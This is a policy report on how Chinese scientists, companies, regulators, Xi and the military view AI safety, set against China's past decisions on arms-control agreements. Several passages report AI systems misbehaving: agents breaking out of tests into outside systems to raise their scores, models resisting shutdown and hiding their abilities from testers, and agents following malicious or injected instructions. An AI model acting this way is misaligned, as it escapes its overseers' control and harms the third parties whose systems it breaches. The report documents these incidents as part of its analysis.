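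### Scientists

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and HongJiang Zhang, then chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so some of China's leading AI experts share the concern. However, these few signatories may not be typical.

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked for similar views in Chinese-language sources. They first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, then for terms they found along the way, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to senior academics likely to advise them. They found a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself,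 would end in catastrophe by default. Fang Binxing, an engineer best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, warned in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own survival.

The two authors searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that well-placed Chinese experts hold such views, but not how many do. They describe those who worry about human extinction as an influential minority. Siddiqui and colleagues read whole documents, which makes their study less prone to this problem, and they found much less about runaway AI in Chinese texts than in American ones. Both studies rely on material from 2024 or earlier, before AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

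Research papers are better evidence of concern than signatures because they take months of work. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI. Eleven research groups had written a substantial share of them. Some of the papers tested models for a tendency to seek power, which suggests that Chinese scientists care about more than censorship. The field was still small compared with China's large output of AI research.

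It is also unclear how much officials listen to experts. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes an intense academic debate that seems to have had limited influence on policy. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that AGI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon.

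### What companies do with their models

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the 16 companies that signed commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of commitments. Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in both countries. China Media Project quotes him but argues that the Communist Party's political goals for AI severely limit what individual Chinese companies and scientists can do.

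Executives at Chinese AI companies have begun to talk more openly about AI risk. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently discussed AGI in public and stressed safety evaluation. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department.

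Chinese developers appear to be weaker on published safety plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no safety framework at three of the developers it reviewed. A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The three developers were probably DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, since the big American companies had published their frameworks.

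The best American companies have written down much more than the Chinese ones, but their documents also have large gaps and don't fully bind them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute also wanted Anthropic to restore promises to pause that the company had weakened.

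The difference in practice showed in August 2026, when Z.ai finished GLM-5.3, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company usually publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and modify a model, but it held these back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the testing, and contrasts the delay with the lasting limits at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organizations must register to use the models most capable of hacking.

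A two-week delay is enough time to warn defenders and fix some flaws. It does not solve the main problem with open weights, which is that users can strip out the safeguards and the company cannot recall the model. Still, Z.ai accepted the delay despite fierce commercial competition, which suggests it took misuse seriously.

Moonshot AI gave up some of its model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the safer version was still far better at hacking than anything Moonshot had released before.

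Tests of finished models have produced less favorable results. CAISI, the US government's testing center, found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. The Chinese state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, got around the controls of a British government test environment in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

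Concordia AI runs the broadest Chinese monitoring effort. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a platform that tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These results suggest that companies are making more progress on misuse, which governments already find easy to discuss, than on loss of control. They don't show that Chinese developers are uniquely careless, because the platform also covers American companies.

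Outside pressure on Chinese companies to take AI safety seriously is growing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes voluntary assessments that Chinese companies can register for with a government-linked research institute. Thorbecke (2026) argued in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

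### Regulators: three editions of one framework

The clearest official evidence comes from TC260, a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet and AI regulator. It has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The Straits Times compares the first two editions, and the latest is *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

| Edition | What it says about AI escaping control |
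|---|---|
| 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle |
| 2026 | Some models have already resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers or broken into outside systems |

Two years earlier the danger was speculation about the future, but the 2026 edition lists reported events. It counts disobedience among the ordinary flaws of AI models, along with made-up answers and weak resistance to attack. One passage describes models that broke out of a test and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. American safety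 researchers raise many of the same concerns.

Other passages have less to do with that worry. TC260 calls promoting innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. It also warns that badly chosen training data could lead models to produce illegal information, which in China includes political speech that the party forbids.

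The framework is not binding. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment called the 2025 edition a useful sign of how China's AI policy community thinks and a possible preview of technical standards and regulations. Some of these have begun to appear. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times, though that phrase could cover anything from an agent that deletes the wrong files to one that hides from its operators.

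AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that TC260's long study of agent safety concentrated on near-term problems such as data leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The committee also called for limits on agents' autonomy and for ways to intervene. Work on six of the eight standards it proposed is due in the next year or two, so those standards will be a better measure of the regulators' priorities than the framework.

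In February 2025, China also launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. At the time, China's leaders were promoting AI as a source of economic growth. The Carnegie Endowment observed both more concrete discussion of catastrophic risks and a continued push for growth and self-sufficiency.

### Social stability and information control

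Chinese officials often worry more about the content AI produces than about losing control of it. In a 2024 document that Wasil and Durgin quote, TC260 tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row. A company can check automatically every day that it is following the suspension rule, but it is much less clear what an engineer would have to do to be cautious about self-copying models.

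The security services tend to see new dangers the same way. In March 2026, when an AI agent called OpenClaw became popular in China, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could cause it to leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a reference to the software's nickname, and warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. Posts about the manual got more than a million views on one social network, according to AI Safety in China.

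The May 2026 New York Times article *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?* reports that Chinese researchers and officials have more often stressed social stability and state security, while Americans have stressed pathogens, accidental nuclear war and superhuman AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings says that even the experts in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue could not agree on what "loss of control" means.

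The concern about runaway AI is more than a cover for censorship, since the passages on deception and shutdown in the 2026 framework would be useless for that purpose. Chinese officials can worry about both runaway AI and losing control of information, but they have far more staff, rules and daily practice devoted to controlling information, so money and attention will tend to go there first.

### Xi and "secure and controllable" AI

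In July 2026, Xi spoke for the first time at China's main AI conference. He asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Safety was the second of his four themes, after innovation and open source. In the same passage, he opposed stretching the idea of national security and putting one country's security above that of others, a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology controls.

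The official phrase in English is "secure and controllable". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that "controllable" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A Chinese bank's chatbot could therefore do exactly what its developers built it to do and still be "uncontrollable", because it discusses the Tiananmen protests, because hackers can get into it, or because it runs on American chips that Washington could cut off.

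Arcesati thinks Xi meant something more in July, because he used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*. He had used it in January about future technologies in general, but this was his first known use of it about AI. He also distinguished the "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which may show concern about flaws in the models themselves. She is still unsure whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The day before the speech, an essay in the party's main theory journal described human control as including the preservation of human judgment and power, which is a broader and vaguer idea than stopping a model from disobeying.

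Xi has added little detail since. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a major topic during his visit to Washington in September. However, China described the new dialogue only as an exchange on "risks and benefits". In Shenzhen in November he again called for human control. Even vague statements like these matter in China because officials and companies look to them for permission, and a regulator who wants stricter tests can now quote Xi.

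Other senior officials have expressed different fears. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cybersecurity could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. The danger Chen described comes from powerful tools controlled by Americans, which gives China a good reason to strengthen its defenses and build equally powerful models, but not obviously a reason to slow down.

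### The armed forces

The Chinese military has said far less in public about losing control of AI than civilian regulators have, and most of what it says about AI is enthusiastic. Xi has repeatedly told it to speed up "intelligentization", the use of AI throughout the armed forces, and wants it basically modernized by 2035. At a 2025 parade, the military displayed drones designed to fly autonomously beside fighter jets.

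Chinese defense writers have doubts about military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. He found experts who questioned whether China had the data, sensors and networks that military AI needs, and whether commanders could trust the results. This is evidence that the military knows AI can fail, but an officer who thinks a targeting system is unreliable may simply ask for more money to improve it.

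The fullest recent Chinese discussion of escalation is by Qi Haotian, a civilian scholar at Peking University, in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues. He warns that opaque algorithms and bad data could mislead commanders, and that faster decisions make escalation more likely. He writes that a high-speed battlefield could outpace human commanders or "seduce" them, turning an isolated incident into a confrontation nobody can contain. He sees the greatest difficulty in nuclear and other strategic systems, where AI is used at many points in a large network of people and machines.

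Qi's views can't be taken as those of the armed forces, and the defense community seems more suspicious of talks than he is. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who favors dialogue, told the New York Times that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defense, see American safety proposals as a trap to slow China down. They point out that Trump was loosening restrictions on AI at home. These scholars may accept that AI weapons can fail and still oppose any agreement about them.

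### Would the worry outweigh competition?

Open models are the best test so far of whether Chinese officials are concerned about AI risk, because restricting them would mean giving up large benefits. Free Chinese models attract users around the world. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that they also help China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Jamestown thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", with different rules for models of different risk.

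Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also expects stricter rules and more testing before release, but she said in DigiChina's forum that Xi isn't ready to give up open source. In October 2026 China introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI said they did not mean the end of open weights. Arcesati had warned in July that such controls might reflect fear of losing technology to foreigners as much as fear of unsafe models. Even a ban on publishing weights would therefore not clearly show concern about AI risk.

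Qi Haotian says that recognizing shared risks is not enough to break the cycle of suspicion, and that China and the United States could "win the race but lose security". American companies and officials also say that AI could escape control and have also kept building it, so if continuing to compete shows that China's concern is insincere, it shows the same about American concern.

Competition may be part of why Chinese officials have become more interested in safety. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, argues that Beijing treated the dangers of advanced models as distant while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, and took them more seriously as the gap narrowed. She leaves open whether the change is sincere or a bid for influence abroad. If she is right about the cause, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead might make Chinese leaders more afraid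 of American AI, as he expects, but less worried about losing control of their own.

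## What led China to sign or refuse earlier security agreements

McGuire expects China to accept limits on AI only under pressure. Chinese officials ask the stronger side to show restraint first, and supporters of dialogue hope experts can change minds. China's earlier decisions on nuclear tests, hacking and military AI offer a way to check all three views.

There are five common explanations for those decisions, and each implies a different record:

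- If pressure decides, China signs when refusing would cost it trade, aid or technology, and its compliance slips once the threat fades.
- If reputation decides, China signs when it would otherwise stand alone, especially in front of developing countries. It refuses comfortably when other great powers refuse too.
- If reciprocity decides, China accepts limits when its rivals accept matching ones.
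- If low cost decides, China signs agreements that leave its plans as they are, or puts off signing until it has built what it wanted.
- If learning from foreign experts decides, Chinese specialists change their minds first and then persuade their leaders.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same decision. Pressure and reputation are especially hard to separate, because an isolated government usually faces both. The timing of the decision and the arguments Chinese officials used among themselves help to tell them apart.

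### Six tests in 25 months

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, is the most useful case because it required China to give up something its armed forces wanted. Gill and Medeiros (2000), in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, call China's signature in September 1996 the first time it accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons in a multilateral agreement. China had already joined treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica, but none really limited its nuclear forces.

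On October 5, 1993, China promised to help conclude a nuclear test ban by 1996. It also carried out a nuclear test that day, although the other four nuclear powers had stopped testing. After negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994, China tested six more times in 25 months, about twice its usual pace. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update 1999* (1999) says China was trying to develop smaller, more powerful warheads while it still could.

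China conducted one of these tests on May 15, 1995, four days after the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extended it indefinitely and agreed that the nuclear powers should show "utmost restraint" in testing. According to UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations, the Chinese military had first scheduled the test for early May, when the treaty's members were still meeting. Diplomats from the other nuclear powers apparently talked Beijing into waiting.

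Japan suspended its grants to China in protest, though not the loans that made up most of its official funding. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near the test site, complained too. France resumed testing that September but finished in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing.

On June 8, 1996, China tested again and said it would hold one more test before September and then stop. The Independent reported that China had previously insisted on its right to test until the treaty took effect. The last explosion, on July 29, was small, and Beijing announced its moratorium the same day.

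### What China asked for and what it gave up

For more than two years, China demanded an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers had once hoped to use for mining and excavation. Sha Zukang, who led its delegation in the later stages, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not renounce a technology that might prove useful. Almost every other delegation objected, because the device used in a peaceful explosion is essentially the same as a bomb. Most delegates assumed at first that the demand was a bargaining chip, but they began to wonder whether China meant it as the country risked more and more of its prestige on the issue.

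India made things harder for China by proposing that any country that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, meaning India, should have the same right. Iran and Russia proposed compromises, which several governments liked until campaigners pointed out that weapons laboratories could use such a clause to justify new research. On June 6, 1996, two days before its second-to-last test, China said it could accept a temporary ban on peaceful explosions. Canada then helped it draft a clause that allows a review conference to consider a request for a peaceful explosion, but all the treaty's members would have to agree, first at that conference and then at another called to amend the treaty. The clause let China say it had preserved the option, while other countries could be confident that no request would ever be approved.

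China also wanted inspection requests to rest on the treaty's own network of sensors and not on intelligence such as satellite pictures, since the United States and Russia had far more such intelligence. An Indian institute, the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), notes that China opposed combining the two throughout the negotiations. The treaty allows both. China also asked that inspections need approval from two-thirds of the 51-member Executive Council, or 34 votes. The treaty requires 30, halfway between that and a simple majority of 26.

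China held firm on one demand, that the treaty take effect only after every country capable of testing had joined. Britain and Russia also favored this condition. The final text names 44 countries that must ratify the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it, and the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, so no country can use it to demand an inspection of China's test site.

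### Why China signed

Gill and Medeiros interviewed Chinese officials about the internal argument over whether to sign. The military and the weapons laboratories said that China was "not technically ready" to stop testing. They worried that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing and might build missile defenses. The foreign ministry replied that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would help keep the international environment peaceful while China's economy grew and would encourage Washington and Moscow to disarm. The leadership sided with the ministry.

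There is good evidence that concern for its reputation influenced China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Johnston's *Social States*, a study of China's behavior in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000, uses the treaty to argue that social pressures can lead a state to cooperate against its material interests. The Chinese government said its moratorium on nuclear testing was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, by Zou Yunhua, an officer who served in the Chinese delegation, cites a wish to move with the trend of the times, along with China's need for a peaceful environment and its long-declared support for abolishing nuclear weapons.

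Direct pressure from other governments is a less convincing explanation. A former Chinese negotiator recalled in China Daily (2014) that Washington had "exerted great pressure upon China", and some analysts think China canceled a test in the fall of 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese aid. But Gill and Medeiros infer that Chinese leaders had decided in principle by 1993 or earlier to sign, at least a year and a half before Japan suspended its grants. Japan could have influenced when China stopped testing, but probably not its decision to sign.

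Scholars disagree most about how much the nuclear test ban constrained China. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy* (1997), by Sun Xiangli, a physicist in China's weapons complex, concludes that the ban constrained China more than it did the other nuclear powers. China had conducted about 45 tests, and the United States more than 1,000. *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, by Hui Zhang of Harvard, has since weakened this argument by using newly analyzed Chinese sources to show that China could make smaller, lighter warheads than some had thought. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, takes the book as proof that most analysts badly underestimated what China had achieved by 1996.

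Sun and Zhang can both be right. China may have had more to lose from a ban than the United States did and still have finished the designs it needed most. Chinese weapons scientists and American hawks also had reasons to exaggerate, since the scientists wanted credit for a sacrifice and the hawks wanted to show how dangerous China is. But China's generals would hardly have fought the treaty if China had nothing to lose from it. China seems to have signed for the sake of its reputation, and to have waited until it had tested six more times because of what it would lose under a ban. The long argument over peaceful explosions, whatever its original purpose, gave the scientists time.

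The evidence that foreign experts changed Chinese minds is thin. Li Bin, a physicist who joined the delegation in 1996, had held a fellowship at MIT and Princeton, according to the Carnegie Endowment. People like him made China a more capable negotiator. But the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began only in the mid-1990s, too late to have produced a decision that leaders had apparently made by 1993. Gill and Medeiros also found that officials defended the treaty by appealing to China's national interest rather than to shared security.

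Whether China has kept its word is now in dispute. In October 2025 Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organization, praised China's role, according to Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025). Just over three months later Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno said China set off the device in an underground cavity that muffles seismic waves, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*. If he is right, China has avoided tests that outsiders can easily detect while secretly conducting at least one that was harder to detect.

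### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and sales to Iran

China joined the NPT in March 1992 after denouncing it for years. Gill and Medeiros see the decision as part of China's diplomatic campaign to repair its image after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. France, the only other recognized nuclear power outside the treaty, had announced in 1991 that it would join, so China would soon have been the only one outside it. The treaty also let China keep its nuclear weapons, so China could improve its reputation while giving up little.

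Chinese companies made money selling weapons technology to Iran, and hardly any government except Washington objected strongly. In 1987 the Reagan administration froze a plan to loosen limits on technology exports to China because China had sold Silkworm anti-ship missiles to Iran. By March 1988, China had privately promised to stop, and the freeze ended. In 1997 President Clinton offered to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation with China. China promised in writing to begin no new nuclear projects with Iran and canceled a uranium plant that would have filled a gap in Iran's nuclear program.

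These are the clearest cases of pressure working, though Washington also offered something in return both times. China complied unevenly. It seems to have stopped selling complete Silkworms, but it helped Iran build its own version. McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms-control commitments "poor", which is too sweeping for its nuclear promises but fair for its missile promises. Chinese companies repeatedly found loopholes in the commitments.

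### Refusing talks with Washington and Moscow

In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into nuclear talks with Russia, but China refused. Stutte (2021), in *Want US-China Nuclear Arms Control?*, blames the refusal equally on American bad faith and on Washington's habit of ignoring China's position. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said in July 2020 that China would gladly join if the United States first cut its nuclear arsenal to the size of China's.

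Reciprocity explains much of China's refusal to join nuclear arms talks, but China's condition for joining has changed. Gill and Medeiros note that in the early 1980s China said it would consider talks after the superpowers had cut their arsenals by half. By 1988 it wanted "drastic" or "substantial" cuts and no longer gave a number. The American stockpile has since shrunk by more than 80 percent, and China still says the time is not ripe. China can point out that the United States has about six times as many warheads as it does, but nobody can tell from its statements what ratio would be enough.

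China has also stayed out of an agreement that matched its own declared aims. It has called for the abolition of nuclear weapons since 1964, and it was the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers that did not vote against starting negotiations on a treaty to ban them (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). It then boycotted the negotiations and never joined the treaty. The other nuclear powers also stayed out, so China was not alone, whereas it had been in 1996.

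Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, thinks outsiders have attributed China's small nuclear arsenal to principle when the reason was poverty. Mao kept the arsenal small because, as he put it, there was no point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". If Zhao is right, the decisions China made when it was poor are an uncertain guide to what it will accept now.

Another reason for caution is that China's foreign ministry may not know what the military is doing. In 2019 Fu Cong told an international conference that a launch-on-warning posture would be incompatible with no first use, apparently unaware that the Chinese military was already pursuing such a posture. The ministry won the argument over nuclear tests in the 1990s, but it can't easily influence programs it doesn't know about. It could also be unaware of military work on AI in early warning.

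### The promise not to steal trade secrets

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. A little over a year later, just before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. In September 2015 the two presidents agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets to help its companies, though the agreement still allowed spying for national security.

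Given the timing, the threat of sanctions almost certainly mattered. But pressure alone had led China to walk out in 2014, and the difference by September 2015 was that Xi had a state visit to protect. China made similar promises to Britain and in the G20 later that year, though neither was threatening sanctions, so it probably also thought such promises would help its image.

The promise seemed to work for a while. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but it said the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It thought the indictments, Xi's reorganization of the military and his anti-corruption campaign had all contributed. Some of the hacking may also have become more skillful and harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking the agreement, and the Justice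 Department charged two Chinese hackers with a campaign that had continued after 2015. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had much less goodwill to lose.

Kimmel attributes the failure partly to the wording. The hacking agreement banned theft intended to give companies an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. China was better at keeping promises about things that others could name and count, such as reactors for Iran. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which refers to "major" actions and "involved" humans, looks more like the hacking agreement.

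### Talks that China cut off over Taiwan

After Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, China cut off eight channels with the United States, three of them military. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but the military channels did not resume until the Woodside summit a year later. China had responded to a dispute over Taiwan in a similar way in the late 1990s, when it stopped reporting its arms trade to a UN register because the United States had listed its weapons sales to Taiwan there.

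The official nuclear talks followed the same course. On November 6, 2023, Mallory Stewart of the State Department met Sun Xiaobo, the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, in Washington for the first such talks in nearly five years. The Americans proposed practical steps to reduce nuclear risks, and later complained that China had given no substantive reply. When China suspended the talks on July 17, 2024, over American arms sales to Taiwan, no second round had taken place, so it gave up very little.

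The suspension also did not stop Xi from agreeing in Lima four months later to the sentence on nuclear decisions. China seems to use regular talks as leverage because Washington wants them, while its leader remains free to agree to a short text at a summit.

### Military AI: three summits and a declaration

Since 2023, governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in September 2024, China declined to endorse a more detailed document that included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of about 85 governments signed the final declaration, and neither China nor the United States did.

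China has also never endorsed the Political Declaration that Washington launched at the Hague summit, although more than 50 countries have. Beijing's dislike of rules drafted by Western countries and their allies, and its reluctance to say anything specific about nuclear command, seem to explain its refusal of this text and the Seoul document better than other motives do. Neither text is binding, which should have made signing easier, and the United States had accepted both, so reciprocity should also have favored signing. Concern for its reputation doesn't explain the refusals well either, since about 60 countries endorsed the Seoul document.

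China has objected less at the UN. In 2024 a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* does not list China among the opponents or abstainers. Klare reports that a year later the United States switched to voting against a similar text because it feared a step toward global governance of AI. China was again not among the opponents, but it abstained on the narrower resolution 80/23, which asked for safeguards in nuclear command.

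### Autonomous weapons

In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such a weapon as one that is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, kills indiscriminately and learns to exceed what its makers expected. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets but obeyed a recall order would fall outside the ban. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China could support the ban while giving up almost nothing. In 2023 it abstained when the General Assembly voted on a broader resolution about autonomous weapons.

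The main negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. In 2023 its members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

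In November the convention's members promised to develop new rules within two years. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the deal, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the deal left open whether the rules would be binding. China, a member, went along with the consensus. Because other countries objected, it did not have to show how strict a rule it would accept.

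### The cases compared

None of the five explanations fits every case. Reputation best explains the cases where China would have been the only major power to refuse, and pressure best explains those where Washington wanted something specific and offered a reward for it. In the table, "yes" means that China's decision fits the explanation, whether it signed or refused.

| Case | Pressure | Reputation | Reciprocity | Low cost | Learning |
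|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the NPT, 1992 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
| Signed the test ban, 1996 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly, after six more tests | Weak evidence |
| Ended nuclear projects with Iran, 1997 | Yes, with a reward | Partly | No | No | No evidence |
| Promised not to steal trade secrets, 2015 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No evidence |
| Stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Yes, little pressure to join | Yes, no nuclear power joined | Yes | Yes, joining would cost a lot | Unclear |
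| Refused three-way nuclear talks, 2019–20 | No, pressure failed | Partly | Yes, but the condition moved | Yes, limits would cost a lot | Unclear |
| Endorsed the Hague call on military AI, 2023 | No evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Declined the Seoul document, 2024 | Unclear | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Declined the A Coruña declaration, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, Washington declined too | Yes | No | Unclear |
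| Joined the Geneva consensus on autonomous weapons, 2026 | No evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

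## What concessions might move Beijing

In 1988 and 1997, Washington combined pressure on China with access to American technology, and China promised to give up sales to Iran. In a similar bargain on military AI, Washington would have to offer something Beijing wants more than the freedom it would lose. Beijing blocked most of the chip sales that Washington licensed in 2026, so chips, the obvious candidate, may not be enough. The offers Beijing would value most, such as a promise of no first use, would require Washington to concede far more than it ever has for a pledge about AI. Treating China as an equal would be a much smaller concession, and China has responded to it before, but it will probably lead only to more statements of principle.

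### The H200 licenses

After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip that is still better than Huawei's. Officials began considering applications one by one in January 2026. The offer was serious. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

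Washington licensed ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia chips, but in July *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

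Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed "a paucity of orders", but that can't be the whole explanation. AsiaOne also reports that Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, leaving about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. That is four-fifths of what ten companies could have bought under the reported limit of 75,000 chips each. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Chinese companies need more computing power and presumably wanted the rest, but their government wanted them to depend less on American technology.

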